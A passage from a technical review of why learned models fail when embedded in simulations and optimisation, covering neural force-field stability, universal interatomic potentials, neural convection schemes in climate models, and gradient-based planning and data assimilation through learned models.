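In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether accurate forces lead to stable simulations. They compared nine networks on four small organic molecules, liquid water, a short peptide and a solid lithium conductor. For each organic molecule, they trained on 9,500 arrangements of its atoms, measured the force error on 10,000 others, and ran five simulations of 300 picoseconds (600,000 steps) each. They counted a simulation as failed once any bond length was wrong by more than half an ångström. For water, they checked whether the typical spacing between atoms had become unrealistic.

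The table gives results for naphthalene and water. For water, 10,000 structures were available for training and validation. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, and times are averages in picoseconds.

| Network | Naphthalene: force error | Stable time (of 300) | Water: force error | Stable time (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP | 1.1 | 300 | 1.5 | 500 |
| GemNet-T | 1.5 | 8 | 0.7 | 25 |
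| SphereNet | 1.5 | 6 | 16.1 | 500 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.9 | 25 | 1.3 | 7 |
| PaiNN | 3.8 | 300 | 5.1 | 12 |
| DimeNet | 5.7 | 85 | 1.4 | 30 |
| ForceNet | 9.9 | 300 | 10.9 | 7 |
| DeepPot-SE | 13.4 | 246 | 5.8 | 247 |
| SchNet | 22.5 | 18 | 9.5 | 232 |

On water, GemNet-T had the smallest force error but failed after 25 picoseconds, while DeepPot-SE had eight times the error and lasted ten times as long. A stable simulation can still be too inaccurate to be useful. SphereNet completed every water run, but its estimate of how fast the molecules diffuse was off by 2.23 units when the correct value was 2.3. NequIP was both accurate and stable on water and on the lithium conductor, a solid whose atoms mostly stay near their places. On the conductor, networks with smaller force errors also tended to predict diffusion better.

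More training data always helped DeepPot-SE, but GemNet-T remained unstable on water even with 90,000 structures. Shorter time steps did not help GemNet-T either, which suggests that the problem was in the predicted forces rather than the numerical integration. In the individual failures that Fu and colleagues examined, the system behaved normally for a long time before a few atoms reached an impossible arrangement. The extreme forces there then spread very quickly to the rest of the system.

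They also found evidence that it helps to derive forces from an energy. GemNet-T does this, while the otherwise similar GemNet-dT predicts forces directly. On the peptide, all six simulations with GemNet-T ran to completion, and none with GemNet-dT did.

A force model can have a low average error and still be inaccurate on important arrangements of atoms, because those arrangements are rare. Fonseca, Poltavsky and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Molecular Force Fields Across Configurational Space*, sorted 320,000 arrangements of salicylic acid into 50 groups and measured the error in each. The worst group contained a few hundred arrangements in which two parts of the molecule share a hydrogen atom. If 300 arrangements have ten times the usual error, they raise the average by less than 1%. Fonseca and colleagues repeatedly added examples from the worst groups to a small training set, which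 cut the error on rare arrangements by up to half. This method only works for arrangements that are in the reference data.

### Learning from crude forces

Researchers usually fill holes with active learning. They run the simulation until it reaches suspicious arrangements of atoms, calculate the forces there with density functional theory, add them to the training data, and retrain. Like DAgger in robotics, this collects data from states that the model itself reaches.

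Active learning can take a great deal of computation. Guan and colleagues used it to model the burning of hydrogen, which involves 19 reactions. After 50 rounds and 46,182 additional calculations, the simulations were still sporadically unstable. They therefore calculated the force with density functional theory whenever the network seemed likely to fail. In the 2026 study of the 149-atom cluster, active learning did not stabilize every network either. PaiNN and Allegro remained unstable after about 100 added structures each, although this is a small number compared with the hydrogen study.

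Yuan and Head-Gordon tried to avoid active learning. They first trained a network on forces from a classical force field, which uses simple formulas that treat bonds roughly like springs. These formulas are inaccurate, but they push atoms apart when they are too close and pull bonded atoms back when they are too far apart. To cover unphysical arrangements, they made 100,000 examples by randomly shifting every atom in a molecule by about 0.2 ångströms in each direction. Heating would produce comparable distortions only at about 45,000 kelvin. They then trained the network further on a much smaller set of accurate quantum calculations.

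For aspirin, networks without the crude pre-training often broke bonds within tens of picoseconds, which is physically impossible at 500 kelvin. Training them on more quantum data reduced their force error but did not make them noticeably more stable. Pre-training fixed the instability, even when it used only the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the attraction and repulsion between pairs of atoms.

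For liquid water, the ordinary network had a hole where the angle between a molecule's two bonds exceeds 150 degrees (the normal angle is about 105). A molecule that fell into this hole became almost straight, collided with a neighbour and ruined the simulation. Yuan and Head-Gordon pre-trained a network on single water molecules only, and it then learned the forces between molecules from quantum data. The resulting simulation was stable for all 100 picoseconds and gave an accurate diffusion rate.

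Hydrogen combustion was a harder test because it involves breaking and forming bonds, which the classical formulas do not allow. Yuan and Head-Gordon pre-trained on eight separate atoms and molecules, such as O₂ and H₂O, and then used only the quantum data from before the active learning. They ran the simulations with metadynamics, which keeps pushing the atoms away from arrangements they have already visited and so makes the simulations more likely to reach holes.

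In the reaction that splits HO₂ into H and O₂, the ordinary network predicted that the O₂ molecule could break apart with almost no energy, so the simulation spent far too much time among false products, and the products looked more stable than they are. The active-learning data reduced this error but did not remove it. The pre-trained network ran stably and produced the right products. A second reaction showed the same pattern. For the remaining reactions, active learning had already worked, and pre-training gave the same results without the extra calculations.

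Random shifts move the atoms in every direction, including those in which ordinary data barely vary. The crude formulas supply slopes that at least point back toward realistic arrangements. A simulation needs little more than this in unrealistic regions, because it should leave them at once. The method still doesn't cover chemical species that nobody included. Yuan and Head-Gordon mention hydronium, a water molecule with an extra hydrogen, as a species that was not anticipated in the combustion model.

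### Training on simulations and on new molecules

Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, correct a network using its own failures. They run many simulations in parallel until a set share of them fail, rewind those to just before the failure, and adjust the weights until the simulations reproduce a known average, such as the distribution of distances between atoms. If $g$ is the measured quantity and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustment uses the formula

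$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[g]}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{k_BT}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta}\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[g\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the simulation. If arrangements with broken bonds make $g$ wrong, the formula shows which weights to change to raise their energy. It needs no derivative through the sequence of time steps.

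For aspirin, this raised the median stable time of a SchNet model from 42 to 602 picoseconds, longer than that of a model trained on 50 times as much quantum data. For water, the number of GemNet-T simulations that lasted a full nanosecond rose from one of five to all five. The estimated diffusion rate rose from 1.3 to 2.4, close to the correct 2.3, although diffusion was not used in the training. Force errors on held-out data rose slightly. Many different energy functions can give the same averages, so Raja and colleagues keep the original quantum data in the training objective.

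Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, instead adjust the network for each new molecule. Their network has shared layers followed by two sets of output layers, one that predicts accurate quantum forces and one that predicts the forces given by a faster model. They adjust the shared layers until the second set's predictions for the new molecule match the faster model's forces. The quantum force predictions usually improve as well, because they depend on the shared layers too.

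They trained a network on aspirin, benzene and uracil and used it to simulate naphthalene and toluene. The simulations failed without the adjustment, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter, but with it they were stable and had realistic distances between atoms. In a broader test on 10,000 new molecules, the adjustment reduced the average force error only from 22.9 to 19.9, while the error on familiar molecules was 12.9.

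All of these methods avoid new quantum calculations, but they need different information. Stability-aware training needs a reliable average for the system being simulated, which is easy to get for water but may be impossible to get for a material that nobody has made. The other two need only a crude model of the forces. Pre-training uses it once, and test-time adjustment uses it again for every new system.

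### Potentials for the whole periodic table

Since about 2022, researchers have also trained universal potentials, single networks meant to handle almost any material. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, had energy surfaces that were too flat. They simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin and compared the predicted forces with the true ones. In over 90% of the compounds, the predicted forces were systematically too small.

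The models also underestimated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. At room temperature, a barrier 0.3 electronvolts too low makes a simulated ion hop about 100,000 times too often. Simulations with these models could therefore make a poor battery material look excellent.

Deng and colleagues trace the flattening to training data that mostly cover arrangements near equilibrium, where forces are small. Because the error is regular, a linear correction based on a single quantum calculation for the material removed much of it. More varied training data also help. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports less flattening in the energies, forces and vibrations of models trained only on its new dataset, and reports that fine-tuning on near-equilibrium data brings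 back some of the flattening. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the underlying physical reasons as still unknown.

Multiplying all the forces by a constant cannot correct a slope or curvature with the wrong sign. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, looked for such errors in MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet. If the energy curves downward along some direction, the structure is unstable and should slide toward a new resting place. When exactly two of the three models predicted upward curvature, they were right in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted downward curvature, they were right in only 5 of 56. Even when all three predicted it, they were right in 5 of 14. (The tested directions were the ones in which the models found the least resistance, so errors are probably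 less common in other directions.)

These errors can lead models to predict materials that do not exist. For the compound LiGe₂S, MACE predicted two stable structures with a barrier between them. When Liu and colleagues relaxed both with density functional theory, the two became identical. The same happened to nine of ten false candidates from various models. A researcher who trusted agreement between models would have accepted many of the false instabilities, much as the earlier networks agreed on wrong answers far from their training data.

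A direct check needs only two quantum calculations. Liu and colleagues move the atoms by $h = 0.01$ ångströms in each direction along the suspicious line and compare the forces along it:

$$\text{curvature} \approx \frac{F(-h) - F(+h)}{2h}$$

In 18 new materials, this test rejected 9 of 12 predicted instabilities and confirmed all six predictions of stability. It took 36 calculations instead of the 780 needed to test every direction. A newer model, SevenNet-Omni, was tried on three of the false instabilities and predicted none of them.

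Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *ILMlip* (2026) predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 kelvin. *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from melting a material and cooling it rapidly to make a glass. With the usual procedure, every model tested let the material swell until its density was 1 to 4 grams per cubic centimetre, instead of the correct 10.04. The energies and forces were accurate, but when a simulation controls the pressure, the volume also changes, according to the derivative of energy with respect to volume. A model can predict the forces on atoms accurately and still get this derivative wrong.

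### Learned clouds in climate models

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 kilometres wide or more. Storm clouds are smaller than this, so the model needs a separate formula for how they heat and moisten the air in each column of boxes. Conventional formulas have known faults, and *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) lists the wrong daily timing of storms among them. Researchers have therefore trained networks on simulations detailed enough to resolve storms. The network receives the temperature and humidity at each height and predicts the heating and moistening. A fluid solver then moves the air, which produces the network's next input.

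*Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) examines why such networks can do well on recorded data and then crash the climate model. One network, trained on 80 days of detailed simulation, responded realistically to changes in moisture and stability, but the climate model coupled to it crashed after six days.

The fluid solver adds a feedback that a single-column test does not include. If air rises slightly and carries moisture upward, the network may predict more heating, which makes the air rise faster and carry up more moisture. Whether this feedback keeps growing depends on the network's Jacobian, which describes how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input.

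Brenowitz and colleagues combined the Jacobian with simplified equations for gravity waves, the ripples that buoyancy produces in air. Let $q$, $s$ and $w$ be small changes in the humidity, heat content and vertical speed of the air at every height. For waves of a given length, they change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} q \\ s \\ w \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} M_{qq} & M_{qs} & -\bar q_z \\ M_{sq} & M_{ss} & -\bar s_z \\ 0 & G & -d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} q \\ s \\ w \end{pmatrix}$$

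The four blocks marked $M$ are the network's Jacobian. The other terms describe the fluid. $\bar q_z$ and $\bar s_z$ are the rates at which average humidity and heat content change with height, $G$ is the effect of buoyancy, and $d$ is friction. Each eigenvalue of the matrix describes one wave pattern. The real part gives the wave's growth rate, and the imaginary part gives its speed.

In the analysis, the network that crashed produced many growing waves that moved at 10 to 25 metres per second, and some faster ones. One grew at a rate of 1.29 per day, which would multiply it by about 2,300 in six days. Its structure resembled no known pattern of tropical weather. Growing patterns that stayed in one place also appeared in stable models, so only the moving ones seemed to cause crashes.

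The network had probably learned to treat an effect of storms as a cause. Storms carry moisture to great heights, so a humid upper atmosphere goes along with heavy rain in the data. The network could use that humidity to predict rain, but in the coupled model, moisture high up would then set off a storm below. Earlier work had stabilized the model by removing upper-level temperature and humidity from the network's inputs, and the wave analysis suggests that both removals are necessary. With both inputs removed, the fastest growing wave moved at about 1 metre per second, compared with 50 before. Removing only humidity left growing waves that moved at 100 metres per second.

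The same remedy failed on a network trained with a different climate model, which still crashed after about three days. Its Jacobian was so noisy that the analysis predicted waves travelling at an unrealistic speed of over 300 metres per second, even for a sister network that ran stably for years. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore varied each input at random and averaged the resulting Jacobians. A slope averaged over a distance was more informative than the exact slope at one point, as with the ripple in an earlier section.

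Averaging also somewhat stabilized the climate model itself. When they replaced each prediction with the mean of 128 predictions for slightly different inputs, runs with variations of up to 15% all ended within 21 days, while runs with 20% variations could last much longer. The wave analysis had indicated a sharp drop in growing waves at around 16%, but it used the atmospheric state that preceded a known crash, so it was not quite a forecast. They do not recommend averaging as a general cure, because such large variations take the inputs outside the training data.

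They suspect that crashes happen in two stages: growing waves first push the atmosphere to the edge of the training data, and the network then extrapolates and produces heating without limit. Random forests, an older method that averages stored examples, cannot produce values beyond those examples and seem to be robust when coupled to the simulation.

In 2018, the sister network completed stable simulations of several years on an idealized planet covered by water. It had the same design as the network that crashed within 2 to 15 days, but it had received more tuning, and its training simulation used 8 small cloud columns in each grid cell instead of 32.

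## Differentiating through a chain of model calls

Planning fifty steps ahead with a learned model requires the derivative of the fiftieth state with respect to the first action. Software computes it by multiplying the Jacobians of the calls in between, so errors in the Jacobians compound from step to step, much as errors in the predicted states do. But a rollout can predict every state correctly and still have a gradient ten times too large.

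### The gradient as a product

Suppose a model predicts each state from the previous state and an action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, and a cost $C$ depends on the final state $x_T$. The first action changes $x_1$, the change in $x_1$ alters $x_2$, and so on to the end. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_T}\; J_{T-1} \cdots J_2\, J_1\; \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial a_0}$$

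where $J_t = \partial x_{t+1}/\partial x_t$ is the model's Jacobian with respect to the state at step $t$. Later actions have fewer Jacobians in their products, and the last action has none.

In the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t$, the state changes only when an action changes it, and every Jacobian is 1. If a network learns $1.05x_t + a_t$ instead, the slope of the state after 50 steps with respect to the starting state is $1.05^{50}$, or about 11.5, when it should be 1. With a learned factor of 0.95, the slope is 0.077, which is 13 times too small. Yet in both cases a rollout from $x = 0$ with no actions is perfect, because the network predicts zero at every step.

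If the errors all have the same sign, each factor would have to be within about 0.2% of its true value to keep the gradient within 10% over 50 steps. If each factor were independently too high or too low by about 5%, the errors would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by roughly a third.

An optimizer can compensate for a gradient that is too large by taking smaller steps, but it can't compensate as easily when the error depends on when the action occurs. In the example, all 50 actions have the same true effect on the final state, so the best small adjustment changes them equally. With the factor of 1.05, the network's gradient is right for the last action and about 11 times too large for the first, so the optimizer mostly changes the early actions. With 0.95, it mostly changes the late ones.

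When the state has more than one number, the direction of the gradient can also drift. Suppose the true Jacobian leaves a two-dimensional state unchanged and the learned one rotates it by 2 degrees, an error of 3.5%. After 45 steps, the computed gradient has the correct length but is perpendicular to the true one.

### Exact gradients that are no use

Some gradients are useless even when the model is exact. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially although the state stays within a limited range. Suppose differences grow by 20% per step and the state stays between 0 and 1. After 100 steps, the true derivative is about 80 million. Multiplying it by an initial change of one millionth gives a final change of 80, which is impossible in that range. The derivative is a good guide only for initial changes smaller than about a hundred-millionth.

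Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, studied this problem in conventional simulators, where the derivatives contain no learning error. They illustrate it with the function

$$\ell(x) = 0.1\,\sin\!\left(\frac{wx}{\pi}\right) + \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1$$

which is a broad bowl with a ripple on it. Raising $w$ makes the ripple steeper but no higher, much as adding steps does in a chaotic simulation. Averaging the function over random shifts of $x$ removes a fine ripple and leaves the bowl. Averaging the exact slopes gives the slope of the bowl too, but the number of samples needed grows with $w^2$. An estimate that uses only the function's values does not get noisier as $w$ grows. The earlier ripple was a fault in a network, whereas this one belongs to the true function, so a perfect network would reproduce it.

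*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves the same point for recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves. If such a network settles into chaotic behavior, its training gradients always diverge. Very large gradients are therefore not always a sign of bad training. If a network's gradients stay moderate over long rollouts of a chaotic system, the network has probably not learned the chaos.

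The disturbance test that Chen and colleagues applied to convection networks can distinguish chaos from wrong slopes. If the gradient doesn't predict even the model's own response to a disturbance, the model is chaotic or rough at the scale of that disturbance.

Ke, You and Wang (2026), in *Preconditioned Adjoint Data Assimilation for Two-Dimensional Decaying and Forced Turbulence*, show that even an exact gradient can give poor results in a chaotic system. They tried to recover the starting state of a simulated turbulent flow from later measurements of its velocity, taken at every eighth grid point in each direction. Their adjoint was correct to machine precision, but in a flow driven by a steady force, the error in the recovered starting velocity was 0.545 times the typical fluctuation. The error in vorticity, the local rotation of the fluid, was 2.87 times the size of the true vorticity,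 whereas guessing zero vorticity everywhere would have given an error of 1.

The adjoint had amplified fine structures much more than broad ones as it ran backward in time. To see whether the fine structures carried useful information, Ke and colleagues computed the sensitivity of one measurement in 3,000 realizations of a second flow. Individual sensitivities grew exponentially going back in time, but their average shrank over most of the period, so the growth was mostly noise that cancelled out.

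They then reduced the fine structures in the gradient by dividing each wave component by its wavenumber, the number of waves that fit across the domain. The velocity error fell from 0.545 to 0.016 and the vorticity error from 2.87 to 0.27. This filtering changed the path of the search but not the quantity being minimized. Adding a penalty on rough starting states to that quantity instead, at the one strength they report, left the velocity error at 0.544. Without the filtering, denser measurements did not solve the problem either.

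Filtering works only if the noise and the signal have different scales. In the driven flow, 99% of the energy was at wavenumbers below 5, far from the fine scales that the filter suppressed. In the second flow, which decayed without a driving force, 99% of the energy was at wavenumbers below 34, and the best filter cut the velocity error only from 0.70 to 0.54.

### Planning with a world model

Robots can use the gradient of a rollout to choose their actions. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied why this often works badly. Their starting point was DINO-WM, a world model that works from camera images. A fixed image network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In their simulated tasks the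 planner works as follows:

1. Start with five random actions.
2. Run the world model on them to predict the latent states that follow.
3. Measure how far the predicted states are from the latent state of an image of the goal.
4. Backpropagate through the calls, adjust all the actions, and return to step 2, for 100 rounds.
5. Carry out the first action, look at the result, and plan again.

They compared this planner with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient. That method samples 300 action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the best 30, and draws new samples that resemble them. It repeats this 30 times, so each plan takes 9,000 rollouts.

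In PointMaze, a task in which a ball must reach a target in a maze, Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between the real distance to the target and the distance the model predicted. During gradient planning, the predicted distance fell but the real distance did not, so the gap kept growing. There was almost no gap when the cross-entropy method planned with the same model.

They considered two explanations and tested a remedy for each. The optimizer may lead the model to states unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. Or the predicted distance may vary so irregularly with the actions that gradient descent gets stuck in false minima.

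The first remedy, online world modeling, adapts DAgger. It carries out the planner's actions in the simulator, records the states that really follow, and trains the world model on these corrected sequences. The second, adversarial world modeling, makes small changes to the recorded states and actions and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta,\,\eta}\ \bigl\lVert f(x_t + \delta,\ a_t + \eta) - x_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

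$\delta$ and $\eta$ are the changes that most increase the model's error, within a fixed limit on each number. Finding them exactly would take too long, so the method approximates them with a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. This needs only one extra backward pass and no simulator.

The table gives success rates in percent. In PushT the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, in Wall it goes through a door into another room, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target.

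| Task | Gradient planning | After retraining on corrected plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the difference between 98% and 92% is three attempts and could easily be due to chance. The improvement from adversarial training is more convincing because it appears in all four tasks. It also appears in two tasks in which a robot arm arranges a rope or a pile of small particles.

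Gradient planning with the retrained model took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. The saving should matter more when there are many numbers to choose. In a test on recorded human movement, where each action consists of 48 numbers, gradient planning did better than the cross-entropy method over the longest horizon, even without adversarial training.

### More data or a smoother model

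Agrawal and colleagues found that training on the states the optimizer reaches helped little, even though the simplest explanation for bad plans is that the optimizer leaves the training data. Retraining on corrected plans made no difference on PushT or Wall, and on PointMaze it did not reduce the gap between predicted and real distances. The predicted distance also remained about as irregular a function of the actions as before. Adversarial training smoothed that function, widened the basin around the best plan and reduced the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning work.

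The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Online world modeling, which retrains the model on corrected plans, raised the success rate on PointMaze by 20 points, even though the gap did not shrink. The two remedies also used different amounts of data. Online world modeling used 6,000 corrected plans on PushT and 500 on PointMaze, while adversarial training used about 20,000 recorded sequences on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze. Adversarial training also adds new inputs as well as smoothing the model, so it is partly a way of widening coverage.

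There is still a good reason to expect smoothing to help. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and a single output, the largest error that an attacker can cause by changing each input by up to $\varepsilon$ is

$$\bigl|\,w \cdot x - y\,\bigr| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A slope that the data support reduces the first term, usually by more than it adds to the second if $\varepsilon$ is small. A leftover slope in a direction where the data never vary only adds to the second term, so training removes it. Corrected plans would remove it only if they happened to vary in that direction. A latent state consists of many numbers, so there are probably many directions in which the data never vary.

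These plans used only five model calls, and a 5% slope error in each would compound to just 28%. The errors in the individual slopes must have been much larger than 5%, or the function too irregular for any local slope to be a good guide.

Too much smoothing hurts performance. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed large changes to the latent states, success rates sometimes fell considerably. They suggest that a large change gives a state a different meaning, so the original next state is no longer the right prediction.

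### Blocking the gradient with respect to the state

In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) change the planner and keep the world model as it is. Their method, GRASP, treats the states in the middle of the plan as unknowns. An optimizer adjusts these states and the actions together until each state matches the model's prediction from the previous state and action. Each of these conditions involves a single model call, so GRASP avoids most of the long product of Jacobians.

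They show the advantage on a linear system. If the actions can affect a component of the state that grows by a factor $\lambda$ per step, the curvature of the ordinary planning cost grows at least as fast as $\lambda^{2(T-1)}$, so gradient descent needs correspondingly small steps. For $\lambda = 1.1$ and $T = 50$, $\lambda^{2(T-1)}$ is about 11,000. When the states are separate unknowns, the curvature stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $T$.

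But the optimizer can now change the states directly, and the model's gradients with respect to its state input are very unreliable. Psenka and colleagues give three examples of states far from the goal. In each, a tiny step along the gradient led to a nearby state from which the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal immediately without acting. These altered states are adversarial examples for a world model. A planner that uses them can produce a plan from almost any state to any other, but the plan is physically impossible.

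Psenka and colleagues prove that any differentiable cost minimized at exactly the plans that obey the model must use the model's state gradients. In a two-step plan, the second action must lead from the intermediate state $x_1$ to the goal, so the cost has to depend on the model's prediction from $x_1$. The state gradient is the rate at which that prediction changes with $x_1$. A cost whose gradient never involves the state gradient must ignore the second prediction, so it cannot distinguish a plan that reaches the goal from one that misses.

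GRASP therefore gives up the exact minimum for most of the search. Its cost is

$$\sum_{t}\ \bigl\lVert f(\bar x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t}\ \bigl\lVert f(\bar x_t, a_t) - x^{*}\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $x^{*}$ is the goal and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second sum. The bar means that the software uses the value of $x_t$ but treats it as a constant when it differentiates, which blocks the state gradient and keeps the action gradient. The second sum pushes every action toward the goal. Without it, the plan would settle on whatever the current actions happen to produce. The planner also adds random noise to the states, which helps it find routes around obstacles.

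After every 100 of these steps, GRASP takes some gradient steps through the full rollout, including the state gradients. On PushT with a horizon of 40 simulator steps, or eight model calls, the success rate was 59.0% with these full-rollout steps and 1.6% without them. Using the state gradients in the rest of the search too lowered it from 59.0% to 46.6%. Apparently, unreliable gradients can still refine a plan that is already close to consistent, but do more harm when they guide the whole search.

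At that horizon, ordinary gradient planning succeeded in 51.0% of 500 trials and the cross-entropy method in 61.4%, though the cross-entropy method took about four times as long as GRASP. At 80 simulator steps, GRASP succeeded in 10.4% of trials, gradient planning in 6.4% and the cross-entropy method in 2.8%. However, Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned model, so a plan that reached the goal only because of a false prediction would count as a success. Their results show that GRASP is better at optimizing the model's predictions over long horizons, but not that a robot would reach the goal more often.

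Action gradients seem more trustworthy than state gradients, and a likely reason is that actions have fewer dimensions. An action in PushT is two numbers, and the recorded actions vary in both.

### Correcting the starting state of a forecast

Data assimilation in weather forecasting also needs derivatives through a chain of model calls. The standard method, four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations in a window of time. Leaving out some refinements, it minimizes

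$$C(x_0) = \sum_{k} \frac{\bigl(y_k - h(x_k)\bigr)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

where $y_k$ is an observation at time $k$, $h(x_k)$ is what the forecast implies for it, and $\sigma_k$ is its typical error. The adjoint carries each mismatch back to the start of the window.

Writing an adjoint for a conventional weather model by hand takes a lot of work, but backpropagation provides one automatically for a neural network. Researchers use this by replacing the whole forecast model with a network during the optimization, as in *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024), or by replacing one component of a conventional model.

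Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, took the second approach with the operational global model of the China Meteorological Administration. Their network predicts the drag from certain atmospheric waves in a column of air, from 11 quantities at 89 heights. The adjoint has to multiply a list of sensitivities $y^*$ by the transposed Jacobian $J^\top$. The software never needs to build the Jacobian, which would have hundreds of thousands of entries. It computes the single number $y \cdot y^*$, where $y$ is the network's output, and one backward pass gives

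$$\frac{\partial\,(y \cdot y^*)}{\partial x} = J^\top y^*$$

Xiao and colleagues say developers should compare this result with the adjoint of the original drag formula, but report figures only for forecasts. After six hours, mid-level temperatures differed from the original model's by an average of 0.013 degrees.

*Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that such gradients can be useful. Hakim and colleagues used NeuralGCM, the hybrid of a conventional solver and neural networks, to reconstruct the weather of early 2015 from surface pressure alone. Every six hours of simulated time, they took 50 gradient steps to fit the observations in a window of two to seven days. Conventional systems use windows of about 12 hours and an elaborate table of how errors in different places and variables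 relate to one another. Hakim and colleagues left out the table because they reasoned that few starting states can fit several days of observations.

They checked the result against ERA5, a reconstruction based on far more kinds of data. The height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface is a standard measure of mid-level weather. With a four-day window, the new method's error in this height was 10.65 metres, compared with 23.92 metres for the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which used the same observations and a finer grid. The comparison is fairer at the end of the window, where the new method had no later observations to help it, and its error there was still 38% lower.

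This is better evidence than the earlier reduction in GraphCast's forecast error, because Hakim and colleagues compared the reconstructed weather itself with another source. The comparison is not fully independent, since learned weather models are usually trained on reanalyses like ERA5. Much of NeuralGCM's Jacobian also comes from its conventional solver, so the success may not carry over to a model made entirely of neural networks.

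The researchers also penalized rapid changes in the first time step, because otherwise the search added short-lived noise to the starting state. They set the derivatives for water vapour and cloud to zero, because these would have needed rescaling to match the others. Moisture still looked realistic after 360 rounds, so the winds and pressures evidently determined most of the moisture.

Windows longer than four days gave slightly worse results. Hakim and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method assumes a perfect model, but the model's errors have more time to build up in a long window. The search may also focus on reducing the large mismatches at the end of the window, even if that makes the small ones at the start worse.

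### Training a policy through a model

A planner computes new actions for every situation, whereas a policy learns to choose them directly. One way to train a policy is to run it in a world model and backpropagate the total reward to its weights. The policy then becomes part of the chain. If it chooses the action $a_t = \pi(x_t)$, each factor in the product is

$$\frac{d x_{t+1}}{d x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_t}$$

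A policy can make a system easier or harder to differentiate through. For the system $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + a_t$, the policy $a_t = -0.3x_t$ multiplies the gradient by 0.8 at each step, so it fades. The policy $a_t = 0.3x_t$ multiplies it by 1.4 at each step, which compounds to a factor of about 20 million after 50 steps.

Metz and colleagues saw this with a four-legged robot, again in an exact simulator. The gradients exploded when the policy started from ordinary random weights, but not when those weights were multiplied by 0.01, which kept the largest factors close to 1.

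Training from the full gradient through 400 steps failed completely, despite an extensive search for good settings. Clipping, which limits the length of the gradient, also failed completely. *PIPPS* (2019), a study of policy training with learned models, explains why clipping may not be enough. When the gradient is very noisy, its direction is close to random, so training still follows a random walk even if clipping shortens each step.

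Metz and colleagues got better results with truncation, cutting the chain at regular intervals so that no product of Jacobians exceeded a set number of steps. With very short pieces, the robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, because the gradient contained no information about what would happen later. Long pieces failed as the full chain had. The robot learned to walk only with a narrow range of lengths in between.

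Many methods that use learned models get around this trade-off with a value network, which estimates the total reward from a given state onward. They differentiate through a few model calls and then through the value network, which replaces the rest of the chain. This limits how far slope errors in the world model can compound. But the value network usually learns only from values, often its own estimates, and any error in its slope carries into the policy's gradient.

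The alternative is to estimate the policy's gradient from rewards without differentiating the model. On the four-legged robot, a policy trained with a standard method of this kind easily outperformed every policy that Metz and colleagues trained with the simulator's exact derivatives. Such estimates get noisier as the number of weights grows, while derivatives through the model get noisier as the chain gets longer. A weighted average of the two can be less noisy than either. If the model is learned, though, both estimates rely on the rewards it predicts, and averaging them doesn't correct errors in those predictions.

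## General methods for making an embedded network reliable

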